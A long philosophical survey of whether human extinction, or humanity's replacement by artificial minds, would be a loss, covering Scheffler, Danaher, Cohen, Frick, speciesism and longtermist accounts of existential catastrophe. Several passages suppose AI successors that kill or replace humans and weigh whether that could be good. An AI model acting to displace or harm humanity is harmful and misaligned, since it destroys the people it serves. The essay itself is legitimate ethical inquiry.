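He compares this to a traveller who crosses a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. All the fruit together is worth 110 to her, the oranges alone are worth 100, and having no fruit is worth 0, because she would die. If she loses the apples and then the oranges, she loses 10 in value the first time and 100 the second. It would be silly to conclude that oranges are worth ten times as much as apples, because the apples would have seemed just as precious if she had lost the oranges first. Similarly, our own deaths may be bearable only because others will follow us, and the absence of later people might be bearable if we were going to live on ourselves.

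A fair test would vary one thing at a time. Hiller imagines a choice between the world as it is, where people die and many generations follow them, and a world where people now alive live for as long as humanity would have lasted but nobody new is born. He suspects that most people would choose the long life, though he admits that this is an armchair guess. Niko Kolodny, the editor of Scheffler's book, suggested a choice between dying early with humanity long outliving you and living to old age with humanity dying out when you do. Many people would probably choose to die early, but that would also save billions of living people, so the test does not isolate the value of future generations either.

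Altshuler argues in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife* that death does little damage to our projects because we choose them knowing that we will die, and so choose many that others can take over. Immortals might plan to sail around the universe, and learning that they were mortal would ruin their plans just as infertility would ruin many of ours. Altshuler also thinks that people care about later generations partly because they want to leave traces of themselves, which he considers a modest form of personal survival.

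Johnston adds that something can be necessary for everything we value without mattering more than the things we value. Otherwise the Big Bang would matter more to us than our children. Scheffler had anticipated a similar point about oxygen, and replied that without oxygen we would value nothing because we would be dead, whereas the end of humanity would seem to us a reason to think our projects less worthwhile. This reply shows that humanity's survival is more than a background condition, but not that it matters more than our children. Scheffler's claim that unborn strangers matter more to us than the people we love is therefore unproven. His conjecture is easier to defend, because it is only that mortal people, as they actually are, have many projects that need someone to take them over.

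### What the last generation would keep

Other critics doubt the conjecture itself. Harry Frankfurt argued that a painter could get enormous satisfaction from a marvellous painting even if nobody would be alive to see it a month after her death. Susan Wolf thinks that people in an infertile world could still find enough value in the present to live worthwhile lives. Gray (2017) argues in *Scheffler’s “Afterlife Conjecture” is Not That Compelling* that both of Scheffler's scenarios might leave value and meaning intact.

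Altshuler defends Scheffler by arguing that someone can believe painting is valuable and still lack the motivation for the hard work of producing another picture. He imagines Frankfurt stranded with quill and scroll on an island that will sink before anyone finds it, and doubts that Frankfurt would bother to write a reply to Scheffler.

Philosophy papers do seem to depend on people who come after us, but it is less obvious that singing or gardening does. Some projects would even become more urgent if humans were about to die out. Altshuler points out that saving the African rhino from human destruction would be futile if an asteroid were about to destroy the Earth, but not if humans were about to die out and leave the rhinos behind. The last generation might turn to projects of this kind and live reasonably well, while still regretting the ones it had to give up.

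### Must the people who come after us be human?

Scheffler raised this question in a footnote. He imagined a new species of non-human persons appearing just as humans were about to disappear. He thought they might give us some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history related to ours, but doubted that we would find their existence as good as our own species' survival. In the 2018 book he says that we want the chain of human generations to continue, each producing the next in the familiar way.

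Crocker (2021), in *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?*, thinks culture matters more than this chain. If aliens kidnapped the people of Calgary and raised their descendants with no knowledge of human culture, those descendants would be human, but they could not carry on anything we had begun. Suppose instead that aliens crash-landed among the last humans, who were infertile, and were soon arguing with them about whether Hamlet was truly mad. The humans would still regret their extinction, but less than if their culture were ending too. Crocker thinks whether artificial intelligence could console them in the same way depends almost entirely on whether it could be conscious.

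John Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* goes further and argues that we have reason to build such heirs. Danaher takes from Scheffler the premise that the collective afterlife helps make our lives meaningful, so we have reason to make it more likely. He then argues that artificial offspring could provide a collective afterlife, perhaps a better one than biological children could. By artificial offspring he means manufactured beings that perceive, think and value much as we do but are less fragile. They could do research without tiring and survive long journeys through space, and nobody would have to go through pregnancy to create them. He wants to create them alongside human children, not in place of them.

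Danaher supports the second step with the infertility scenario. Even people who had never wanted children would despair, so they cannot be missing their own genetic descendants. He infers that they miss later beings who would have similar ways of thinking and similar values, and who would be willing to continue our projects. But the scenario does not show this. A stranger's baby would overjoy the last generation, and that baby would both be human and grow up to carry on human culture, so we cannot tell from their joy which of these matters.

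He also retells the asteroid story with artificial offspring as the next generation, and expects their destruction to dismay readers just as much. Hiller's objection to Scheffler applies here too. The asteroid leaves nobody, human or artificial, so our dismay does not show that artificial offspring would be as good as human ones. It would be better to ask people to compare a future with only humans to one with only artificial minds.

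Whether artificial offspring would make a collective afterlife more likely depends on how safely people could build them. If human descendants had a 90% chance of lasting for the next thousand years, and artificial ones independently had a 50% chance, the chance that at least one group lasted would be 95%. But if building the machines cut the humans' chance to 80%, the combined chance would be 90%, the same as if the machines had never been built. Danaher accepts that smarter-than-human robots might threaten our existence and says we should proceed with care. If they killed us, as in the killing case, few people would regard them as keepers of our projects.

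Danaher argues that we can only infer consciousness from behaviour, in humans and machines alike, so we should worry no more that artificial offspring will be unconscious than that our own descendants will be. The worry about machines seems more reasonable, because other humans have brains like ours as well as similar behaviour, whereas engineers could design a machine to behave like us whether or not it was conscious. If people wrongly believed the machines were conscious, they would be in much the same position as those who took Scheffler's drug, comforted by a false belief that someone would come after them.

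### Four projects

Artificial minds could continue some projects much more easily than others. Cancer research is a surprisingly hard case. Successors could finish the science, but the researcher wanted to help patients, and Danaher's offspring would be free from human diseases. Danaher himself says that a cure would lose some of its meaning if nobody later needed it. A world without cancer would not be enough to fulfil the researcher's aim, since the asteroid would bring that about too. For the project to continue, successors would have to be vulnerable to cancer or something like it, or look after humans or animals that were. In the dwindling case, they might achieve the researcher's aim by finding the cure while there were still human patients.

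A mathematical research programme depends much less on what kind of body a successor has. Suppose a mathematician spends forty years on a theory and leaves behind a list of conjectures. Successors would continue her programme if they took up the conjectures because of her work, saw why they mattered and let the answers lead them to new questions. If she only wants the conjectures proved, machines without experiences might be enough. If she wants somebody to enjoy understanding the proofs, unconscious successors would not fulfil that wish.

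Scheffler describes a tradition as a practice that people maintain to preserve what they value beyond a single lifetime. On his account, someone who values a thing believes it is valuable, is open to emotions about it, feels those emotions are deserved, and sees reasons to act on its behalf. Machines that performed Bach's cantatas perfectly every Sunday but felt nothing would preserve the sound without valuing the music in this sense. To continue the tradition, successors would have to be moved by the music and care enough to argue about how to perform it. A religious tradition may also restrict who can take part. If a church taught that only human beings could receive its sacraments, even a devout artificial mind could not carry on those rites unless the believers changed the teaching.

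A family line depends on particular relationships, so a successor's general qualities matter less. If a man wants biological great-grandchildren, no artificial mind could be one. If he thinks adopted children continue the line just as well, an artificial mind might count, provided that his family raised it and it thought of them as its family. A flourishing population of artificial minds elsewhere would not continue his line, just as his neighbours' children don't. He might find the transformation case easier to accept, because a granddaughter who replaced her body part by part would presumably still be his granddaughter. If she had herself copied into a computer, he would have to decide whether the copy was her.

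## The view that humanity is worth keeping for its own sake

Someone with no unfinished projects and no great love of humanity might still think it would be a mistake to let humanity end. Scheffler allows for this because, as Fanciullo notes, he thinks we have some reasons to ensure that future generations exist that do not depend on our attachments. Such reasons would have to come from some value that humanity has for its own sake, and it is hard to find one that a better successor would lack.

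### Keeping the painting you have

The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. This idea might make the search unnecessary. Cohen was a socialist, and this conservatism has little to do with party politics.

Suppose a museum owns a Tintoretto, and a dealer offers a slightly better Picasso on condition that he can burn the Tintoretto. A curator who cared only about how much beauty hung on her walls would accept. Cohen thinks she would be treating the Tintoretto as if it mattered only for the beauty it contains. She cannot decide to cherish a painting only until something better comes along, in the way she can decide to value one.

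She doesn't have to think the Tintoretto is the better painting. *Cohen-Conservatism revisited* (2008), a blog post about a workshop where Cohen discussed the idea, suggests that someone choosing between the two in advance could happily take the Picasso. Someone who already has the Tintoretto, though, would find it hard to give up. Similarly, Cohen's view gives us a reason to keep humans now that they are here, but no reason to be glad that they evolved instead of some wiser ape.

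The bias has limits. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of Cohen's book of that title, writes the condition for replacing a thing as

y − x > Δ(x)

where x and y are the intrinsic values of the old thing and the new one, and Δ(x) is the extra weight that the old thing has as the particular valuable thing it is. Say the Tintoretto is worth 100 and its extra weight is 15. A Picasso worth 110 is a gain of only 10, so the curator should refuse. If the Picasso is worth 120, she should accept, though she may still regret the loss.

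If humanity is like the Tintoretto, we have reason to keep it even if artificial minds would be somewhat wiser and happier. No successor could replace this value, because it belongs to humanity in particular. In the dwindling case, our choice is easier than the curator's because the artificial minds already exist alongside us, like a Picasso already hanging on the opposite wall. Their lives, however good, therefore give us no reason to let humanity end. The main reason against keeping humanity would be the burden on people who would rather not have children.

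Valuing something for its own sake may not always give us reason to preserve it. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) points out that we have no reason to make a sandcastle last for ever, and that someone enjoying a pleasant sensation has no reason to hold on to it if a better one is available. A defender of Cohen therefore has to explain why we have reason to preserve humanity, as we do a Tintoretto, when we have no such reason to preserve a sandcastle.

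Nebel's own proposal is that we have reason to preserve a thing when and because its preservation is good for it. This works well for people, since a woman's survival is good for her, and creating someone happier after her death does not compensate her. It is harder to apply to a species, which feels nothing. But Nebel is inclined to think that things without feelings can also fare well or badly, so that ending a friendship, for example, is bad for the friendship itself. If that is right, the end of humanity could be bad for humanity even in the dwindling case. Readers who doubt this can still accept Nebel's argument for preserving individual people, but it gives them no reason to preserve the species.

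Sass, in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, describes a way to explain our reluctance without any special bias. The pen that Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation may be worth more than a better pen because of its history. The Tintoretto's history might likewise make it worth more overall than the Picasso, in which case the curator who keeps it is keeping the more valuable painting. On this account, humanity has some 300,000 years more history than any successor would start with. That advantage would not be permanent, because artificial minds that we had made would share some of our history and go on to have a long one of their own.

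Bader notes that once the Picasso is in the museum, it too is an existing valuable thing with an extra claim to stay, so the curator should lament the exchange beforehand but perhaps be content with it afterwards. Similarly, a follower of Cohen might oppose replacing us with artificial minds and, a century after it had happened, oppose replacing those minds with humans grown from stored genomes. Nebel thinks loyalty should sometimes remain with the original, and that we would have reason to destroy a good forgery if that were the only way to recover the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*.

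### Frick's forest

In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), Johann Frick compares two reasons for wanting humanity to survive. The first is that we should maximise the number of happy lives ever lived. Frick favours the second, which is that humanity has final value, or value for its own sake, and that the appropriate response is to sustain humanity.

The argument from additional lives has an odd consequence. Suppose 10 billion people live in each of 1,000 generations, making 10 trillion lives in all. If only the number of happy lives matters, it would be just as good for all 10 trillion people to live at once, on many planets, and for humanity to end with them. Frick can say that the second history is worse because humanity lasts for only one generation. Handfield would disagree, since he saw no reason to prefer a longer history with the same number of equally good lives.

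Frick's view also suits people who doubt that additional lives make the world better. Many philosophers are drawn to what John Broome calls the intuition of neutrality, that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. They can still regret extinction if humanity has final value, because we can cherish and protect something without wanting more things of its kind.

Finneron-Burns objects in *‘Humanity’* that this is true of the Great Sphinx of Giza but not of us. We can preserve the Sphinx without carving another one, but humanity is like a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace the old ones. If we ought to cherish individual humans, we could cherish every one of them and still let humanity end by having no children. If instead we ought to cherish humanity as something greater than its members, we need to explain how to prolong it without creating more of them.

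This objection corrects Frick's comparison more than it refutes his view. A forester who plants saplings for the sake of the forest need not think that more trees are always better, and she can stop planting when the forest is healthy. Frick could likewise say that we have reason to create people for the sake of humanity, in whatever numbers will keep it going. Parents have often had children partly to carry on a family or a farm and still loved them for themselves, which may reassure readers who dislike the idea of creating people for the sake of something else.

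The comparison with a forest also helps us think about successors. If the forester replaces every dying oak with a spruce, in a century there will still be a forest, but no longer an oak wood. According to Frick, humanity is special largely because of a set of capacities, including language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, the making and appreciation of art, and a sense of history. Artificial minds might have all of these if they were conscious, but without consciousness they could not appreciate art.

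Even if successors had everything on Frick's list, something might still be lost when humanity ended. Two cathedrals may be valuable for the same reasons, but it would still be a loss if one burned down. So to argue against replacing humanity, Frick needs something like Cohen's point that we should cherish the thing that has the capacities, not only the capacities themselves.

Frick takes "humanity" to mean more than the human species. He imagines humans living as separate generations, each starting from scratch and knowing nothing of the ones before. They would keep the species going, as the descendants of Crocker's kidnapped Calgarians would, but Frick thinks that much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost.

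Fanciullo objects by asking how many bad lives humanity's final value could make up for. It could hardly justify an endless future in which everyone was miserable, and Frick accepts that our reason to continue can be outweighed or cancelled when lives are not worth living. But consider a future with 46 lives worth 1 each and 54 worth −1 each. Its total welfare is −8, and if the survival of humanity adds 10, its total value is 2. This future would count as better than extinction even though most of the lives in it were not worth living. Fanciullo thinks that views like Frick's can avoid such results only through arbitrary restrictions, and he concludes that only welfare gives us reason to prevent extinction.

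The result is uncomfortable, but the same reasoning applies to anyone who thinks that knowledge or beauty has some value apart from welfare, so the objection is not specific to humanity. Fanciullo's alternative is uncomfortable too, because it implies that replacing humanity with an equally happy population would lose nothing, provided the transition hurt nobody.

### Reason and unfinished business

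Perhaps what matters is something that humans do. One candidate is rational activity, such as deliberating and acting for reasons. Owen Clifton argues against it in a 2025 paper in The Philosophical Quarterly, *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?*

According to Queen's University's abstract, Clifton begins with two familiar objections to the utilitarian view that we should postpone extinction to increase the sum of happiness. One is that we have reason to make people happy, but not to create more happy people. The other is that a dystopia might contain more total happiness than a utopia, although only the loss of the utopia would matter terribly. He argues that similar objections apply with more force to rational activity. We have reason to help people become rational, but not to create more rational people. Teaching thirty children to think is valuable,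 but that is no reason to conceive thirty more so that there will be more thinking. A utopia also wouldn't clearly contain more rational activity than a dystopia, since a police state needs planners and informers who reason all day.

If humanity is valuable because it reasons, a successor could easily have the same value. If reasoning does not require consciousness, the machines in the unconscious-successor case might reason far more than we ever did. Someone who would still regret the end of humanity in that case must value something other than reasoning. Clifton's objection also threatens Frick's view if humanity matters only because it reasons, but not if humanity is something to cherish in its own right.

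Jonathan Knutzen's *Unfinished Business* looks for humanity's value in its history. He distinguishes activities worth keeping up from projects worth completing, or at least advancing. Art is his example of the first kind, because it has no clear goal to progress towards. Picasso reportedly said after visiting the prehistoric cave paintings at Lascaux that "we have learned nothing in twelve thousand years". Science does have a goal, the systematic understanding of nature, and extinction would be bad partly because it would stop us getting nearer to it.

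Knutzen argues that the value of this progress does not lie only in welfare. Finding out how common intelligent life is in the universe would be meaningful even if the answer made nobody better off. He considers the worry that this makes history pointless, like a chain of lights passed from person to person, forming a beautiful pattern that nobody ever sees. He replies that people already find science worth pursuing and can give meaning to their own lives by taking part in it.

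He does not think justice gives us a reason to keep humanity going. In his view, we ought to ensure that any future people live under fair institutions, but that doesn't give us a reason to create them. He thinks discovery is a better reason, even though feeding the hungry may be more urgent than launching another space probe.

Knutzen compares science to a relay race that lasts for several lifetimes, in which only the final runner crosses the line but the whole team wins. He describes the later runners as human, but the idea of completing a project doesn't seem to require that. Artificial minds could continue our work if they took up our questions, as a mathematician's successors might take up her conjectures.

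Because this value lies in progress towards a goal, it can end once the goal is reached. Knutzen accepts that if humanity finished its important business, there would be no reason of this kind to avoid extinction, though there might be others. If our successors completed our physics for us, they would remove one reason to keep humans around.

### Loyalty to one's own species

Some people, such as the AI researcher Nina Panickssery, simply want the future to belong to humans or their biological descendants. One could defend this preference as a form of loyalty, but critics call it a prejudice.

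Elon Musk and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly argued about this at a party, though neither of the accounts cited here comes from Page. In Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023), Musk warns that artificial intelligence might replace humans, and Page asks why it would matter if machines surpassed us, even in consciousness. Page accuses Musk of favouring his own species, and Musk replies that he is indeed pro-human. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the two men argue about the subject, wrote in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page objected to treating some forms of life as inferior merely because they were made of silicon rather than carbon.

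The charge is speciesism, a word the psychologist Richard Ryder coined in 1970 and the philosopher Peter Singer made famous. Singer argues that a given pain is equally bad whoever feels it, and that belonging to another species is no better a reason to discount someone's pain than belonging to another race. People often answer that humans are more intelligent than other animals, but some humans are less intelligent than some animals, and we do not think those humans' pain matters less.

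The charge is stronger when the outsiders are artificial minds. Defenders of special treatment for humans could always point to abilities that other animals lack, such as writing novels. But an artificial successor might do everything we do, feel as deeply as we do, and treat others more kindly. Still insisting that the future should belong to us then seems to rest only on ancestry and what our bodies are made of, which is uncomfortably close to why people favour their own race.

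Bernard Williams replied to the charge in his essay *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He agreed that humans have no special importance to the universe, but only because the universe has no point of view, so nothing is important to it. He thought we have to make our judgements from a human point of view, from which someone's being human can be a reason to help her, without any claim that humans are superior. Racists, by contrast, seldom appeal to skin colour alone and usually make false claims about character or intelligence. *‘Humanity’* uses Williams's distinction to suggest that it may matter to us that humans are the ones who make art and do science, even if it would not matter from the point of view of the universe.

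Williams also imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who concluded that the world would be better without us. He thought we could reasonably resist them, and that the right question to ask a human who supported them would be "which side are you on?" Singer answered that people ask this in wars and ethnic conflicts to make any doubt look like treason.

The example does not really show that loyalty to the species is justified, because the aliens threaten people's lives. We could resist them in self-defence, as we could in the killing case, and a decent alien might help us. The dwindling case is a better test of Williams's view because nobody in it is under attack.

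Partiality is not always prejudice. A father may pay for his daughter's education and not for that of a more gifted stranger, and few people would object. Most would object to an employer who hired only members of his own race. Loyalty to a nation can resemble either of these, depending on whether it means looking after a country's language and institutions or despising foreigners. For loyalty to humanity to be more like the father's, several things would have to be true:

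- It must not depend on false beliefs about outsiders, such as a belief that artificial minds cannot suffer, held in the face of good evidence that they can.
- It must respect what we owe to outsiders. The father may not steal from the stranger to pay the school fees, and humans may not enslave conscious machines to secure their own future.
- It must be compatible with being glad when outsiders flourish.
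- It must rest on a real relationship and not only on a shared label.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. Nobody knows more than a tiny fraction of the eight billion people alive, although we depend on one another and inherit one another's languages, inventions and quarrels. But artificial minds that grew up among us would share much of this. If loyalty depends on relationships, a woman may owe more to an artificial friend who helped bring up her children than to a human stranger on another continent.

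A critic could press the comparison with race further by asking why wanting *Homo sapiens* to continue is any better than white nationalism. Some white nationalists say they wish nobody harm and only want their race to continue, and most people find even this repellent. Comparing the nationalist with a Welsh speaker who wants Welsh to survive may help answer the critic. The Welsh speaker loves a particular language, which people of any ancestry can learn, whereas the nationalist objects to interracial marriage, which need not destroy anything worth having.

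Someone who wants the future to include human childhoods, dancing and long family dinners is more like the Welsh speaker. Replacing a species could also lose more than replacing a race, because whole kinds of experience might disappear. Nebel imagines people losing the capacity for sexual pleasure and becoming better at enjoying intellectual pleasures. He thinks the loss would be regrettable even if they felt better overall. Loyalty to a human way of life therefore seems defensible in a way that loyalty to a genome does not. But it would also give us reason to welcome artificial minds that wanted to share that way of life, just as the Welsh speaker should welcome anyone who learns the language.

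### How much better would a successor have to be?

Cohen accepted that a large enough gain could justify replacing a valuable thing, and Sass asks for a principled way to tell when a gain is large enough. If a historic building has become a fire hazard, someone who wants to maximise value can simply compare the total value of keeping it, including its historical value, with the value of a new building. A follower of Cohen must also decide how much extra weight to give the old building, and it is hard to see how they would determine that.

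For humanity, the exact size of the extra weight may not matter much. Suppose we generously make it equal to humanity's entire value, so that a humanity worth 100 should give way only to a successor worth more than 200. A successor civilisation that filled a thousand planets, each worth as much as ours, would be worth 100,000. On Bader's formula, then, Cohen's view favours keeping humanity over a slightly better successor, but not over the vastly better ones that some people hope for.

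The formula can also rule out gradual transformation while permitting sudden replacement, which seems the wrong way round. Suppose again that humanity is worth 100, this time with an extra weight of 15, and that people could improve themselves in ten steps that add 5 each. No single step adds enough to justify giving up what already exists, so we should refuse them all, but we should accept a sudden replacement that adds 50. A defender of Cohen could reply that gradual change does not replace humanity, just as a college that slowly alters its customs is still the same college. This reply depends on how much a thing can change and remain the same thing.

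Bader finds it more promising to say that existing things have a status we must respect than to treat their claim as an extra quantity of value, which he thinks was a mistake. We already think this way about people. It would be wrong to kill someone to make room for another person, even one who would enjoy life a thousand times as much. If humanity had a similar status, successors would not be entitled to replace it merely because they were much better than us. However, it is easier to believe that each person has such a status than that the species does, and in the dwindling case nobody violates any person's status.

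The size of the gain matters only when humans and their successors cannot both have what they need. If they were competing for the last usable energy in the universe, a follower of Cohen might have to admit that a much better civilisation should have it. While there is enough for both, humans have no reason to stop having children just because better minds exist elsewhere.

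## The longtermist view that the loss is the value of the future

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Its supporters think extinction would be bad mainly because of how much good it would prevent, so they firmly defend humanity if nothing would succeed us. But they also take seriously the idea that a successor civilisation could be vastly more valuable than ours, and if something would succeed us, the same reasoning might favour replacing us.

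### Peace and two wars

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the greater difference is between peace and the war that leaves survivors. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because killing the last 1% would also prevent all later history. Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion, so nearly all of that possible history is still to come.

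Even a much shorter future would contain a great many people. Suppose 10 billion people are alive at any time, each lives for 80 years, and humanity lasts another million years. The number of future lives is then

10^10 × 10^6 ÷ 80 = 1.25 × 10^14

or 125 trillion. With 10 billion people alive today, the 99% war would kill 9.9 billion of them. The 100% war would kill only 100 million more, but it would also prevent 125 trillion lives. This assumes that the survivors of the 99% war would recover. But if rebuilding took a thousand years, and hardly anyone lived in the meantime, that war would still prevent only about 125 billion lives, a thousandth as many as extinction would.

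Parfit thought that two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians such as Sidgwick would mourn the lost happiness. People who care more about science, art and progress towards a just world than about the sum of happiness would mourn the loss of future achievements in these areas. He had particular hopes for secular ethics, which he thought many people had begun to study systematically only in about 1960.

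Neither group's reason is specifically about humans. Suppose there were a fourth outcome, in which the war kills every human, but artificial minds go on to live happily, do science and treat one another justly for a million years. The utilitarians would presumably rank this far above the war with no survivors, and perhaps above peace if there were enough of these minds. The other group might agree, unless they thought the achievements had to be human.

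A million years on one planet is also a modest guess. As Newberry reports in *How many lives does the future hold?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the future could contain at least 10^35 human lives within known physical limits, or at least 10^58 if we include digital persons. The smaller number requires people to settle a large part of the reachable universe, for example 10^19 habitable planets that each support a billion people for a billion years, with each person living a century. The larger number assumes that minds running on computers can be persons and that future engineers could run enormous numbers of them.

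These are estimates of what physics allows, not forecasts. But the larger estimate has 10^23 times as many lives as the smaller. So if digital minds can have good lives, and if what matters is the number of good lives, nearly all of the future's potential value is in digital lives.

### Would a good successor prevent the catastrophe?

Longtermists call the events they most want to prevent existential catastrophes. Whether replacing humanity would be one depends on the definition.

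Mogensen quotes Bostrom's 2013 account of existential risk, which covers threats of "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" and threats to drastically and permanently destroy its potential for desirable development. Artificial minds built by humans would be intelligent and originate on Earth. So if they killed us all and then flourished, intelligent life would not have gone extinct in Bostrom's sense, and its potential might be intact.

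The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which sounds limited to humans. The post *Are existential risks just about humanity?* argues that the definition covers the potential of humanity or its "descendants", and quotes Ord saying that his focus on humanity is not meant to exclude the value of other beings. It is less clear whether machines that murdered their makers would fulfill humanity's potential or would have destroyed it.

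Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, first considers defining existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species, and finds this definition unsatisfactory. Humanity will end eventually whatever we do, so only an early end could be the catastrophe. It would also not be worrying in itself if our descendants evolved into another species. And from an impartial point of view, our replacement by artificial intelligence need not be a catastrophe if the AI had the intelligence and sentience that make humans special. Sentience here means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad.

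Greaves therefore proposes the phrase "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". She does not require this life to remain on Earth, because nothing important would be lost if it moved to other planets. But it has to originate here, because unrelated aliens in another galaxy would not make our extinction any less of a loss.

The table applies these definitions to the five cases, assuming that humans end early and that any conscious successors live well.

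| Case | Extinction of the human species | Bostrom's definition | Ord's definition | Greaves's extinction definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No successor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Killing | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Dwindling | Yes | No | Probably not | No |
| Transformation | Yes | No | Probably not | No |
| Unconscious successor | Yes | Only if its development is not "desirable" | Probably | Yes |

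Someone who says the killing case is not an existential catastrophe can still think it the worst crime in history. An existential catastrophe is defined by its effect on the long-term future, so eight billion murders would not by themselves be one.

Greaves adds that even a takeover by unconscious successors need not be a catastrophe if they went on to create large numbers of sentient beings with good lives.

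Her extinction definition also leaves out disasters that people survive, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship. She therefore considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Whether the dwindling case qualifies depends on what "humanity" includes. Suppose that future humans would contribute 1 unit of value and the artificial minds beside them 100. Losing the humans would then remove all of the value of humanity's future if "humanity" means only humans, but only about 1% if it also includes the minds that humans made.

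The judgment also depends on whether we consider the actual outcome or the expected one. Suppose engineers had excellent evidence that their successors were conscious, but the evidence turned out to be misleading. The replacement would have been a catastrophe in its results, even though it might have looked like a good choice in terms of expected value, which weights each possible outcome by its probability. People deciding whether to allow a succession could use only the expected value, because they wouldn't yet know the outcome.

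### The break-even probability

Suppose we have to choose between a future with only humans and one with only successors. The successor future would contain 100 times as many lives, each as good as a human life if the successors are conscious and worth nothing if they are not. Let *p* be the probability that they are conscious, and let the human future be worth 1.

On the total view, an outcome is as good as the sum of the welfare in it. The expected value of succession is therefore 100*p* times the value of the human future, so the two are equal when *p* is 1%, and succession is worth ten times as much when *p* is 10%. The philosopher Derek Shiller has used similar reasoning to argue for replacing humanity.

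The 1% applies only if we have to choose. If humans and successors can coexist, as in the dwindling case, the expected value is 1 + 100*p*, which is always higher than that of succession alone. A supporter of the total view should then want people to carry on, as long as they don't use resources that would do more good elsewhere.

The result also depends on how well the successors live. Suppose a share *m* of their lives is miserable, and each miserable life is as bad as a happy one is good. The expected value becomes 100*p*(1 − 2*m*). The break-even probability rises to 2% if a quarter of the lives are miserable, and to 5% if 40% are. At 49.5%, we would have to be certain that the successors were conscious. If misery counts twice as much as happiness, succession can never break even once a third of the lives are miserable. Above a third, evidence of consciousness would make succession look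 worse, because machines that feel nothing do not suffer.

Next, suppose that all the successors' lives would be good, but humanity has final value *F* that no successor could share. The human future is then worth 1 + *F*, and the break-even probability is (1 + *F*) ÷ 100. If humanity's final value equals all the welfare in its future, succession breaks even at 2%. If it is ten times that welfare, the break-even probability is 11%. Humanity's final value can therefore rule out succession whatever the probability, but only if it is more than 99 times that welfare.

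The numbers are very different if creating happy lives has no value. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, considers a third child she could have had but never did. If the world is no worse without that child, however happy the child would have been, then two futures containing only happy lives are both worth 0, and the probability of consciousness makes no difference.

But most people who think that adding happy lives is neutral also think that creating miserable ones is bad, a combination philosophers call the procreation asymmetry. Suppose one life in a hundred would be miserable in either future. If only those lives count, the human future is worth −0.01 and succession is worth −*p*. The break-even probability is still 1%, but succession is now better only if *p* is below that, so someone who reasoned this way would hope that the successors were unconscious.

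### Other ways of ranking futures

The last calculation adds up the bad lives and ignores the happy ones. Mogensen argues that supporters of the asymmetry should not do this, in a survey of what different theories of value imply about extinction. He bases his argument on a puzzle that John Broome devised.

Suppose Afryea exists alone with a welfare of 5. Compare two worlds in which Beom-seok exists too. In the first, she has 5 and he has 1. In the second, they both have 4. If adding a worthwhile life is neutral, the first world is not worse than Afryea existing alone. The second world is better than the first, since it is more equal and has more total welfare, so it cannot be worse than Afryea existing alone either. Yet she is worse off in it, and the only other change is the addition of Beom-seok's life, which is supposed to be neutral but has cancelled out her loss. Broome calls this kind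 of neutrality "greedy".

It follows that happy lives might cancel the badness of miserable ones, so the asymmetry does not show that extinction would be better. But greedy neutrality can cancel good things too. If Afryea's welfare rises from 5 to 6 when Beom-seok is added with a welfare of 1, similar reasoning shows that the result is not better than Afryea existing alone with a welfare of 5. This is a problem for Frick's view, because trillions of neutral lives might cancel humanity's final value. Supporters of the asymmetry may therefore be unable to say that either a human future or a successor's would be better than nothing.

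Negative utilitarians think that only reducing suffering matters. Critics usually object that negative utilitarians would have to welcome a weapon that killed everyone painlessly. Mogensen points out that this objection leaves out other animals. Negative utilitarianism implies that it would be good if every being that can suffer ceased to exist, but it does not obviously imply that the end of humans alone would be good. Conscious successors might also suffer.

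The total view has to count animals too. People who see humanity as a disaster for animals point to factory farming and the decline of wildlife. Mogensen cites estimates that land vertebrates have declined by 28% on average in forty years. If wild animals have good lives, this decline is a loss to weigh against human happiness, but if their lives are mostly miserable, it may be an improvement. Artificial minds would not need to farm animals, which could count in their favour, but they might have little reason to preserve forests.

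Critical-level views count a life as improving the world only if its welfare is above some level *c*, so that each life contributes its welfare minus *c*. If the critical level is 10, a life at 50 contributes 40 and a life at 1 contributes −9. To show how this could matter for digital minds, Mogensen takes an example from the economist Robin Hanson, who imagines an economy of copied human minds where "spurs", copies that last for minutes or hours, do most of the work. A pleasant hour might be worth 0.01, so on the total view each spur would improve the world slightly. With a critical level of 10, each would make it worse by 9.99, and an economy with many spurs might be a moral catastrophe. This conclusion depends on whether each spur is a separate person or an episode in a longer life.

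The average view ranks outcomes by average welfare, so the number of successors matters little in itself. But the average includes everyone who has ever lived, and most of them were wild animals. If most of those animals had miserable lives, the average may be below zero. Adding a vast population of successors whose lives were bad, but slightly less bad than the average, would then raise the average and so count as an improvement. This seems a good reason to reject the view.

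The future looks worse on views that give weight to how welfare is distributed than it does on the total view. Prioritarians think benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, so a bad life makes the world worse by more than an equally good life makes it better. Egalitarians think it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others, so they may prefer that nobody new is born, because then no new inequalities arise. But this depends on how we measure inequality. If one person has 10 and another has 20, adding 998 people with 20 increases the sum of the gaps from 10 to 9,990 but reduces the average gap between two people. Some egalitarians also see positive value in each pair of people who are equally well off, which would count in favor of creating a million identical digital copies.

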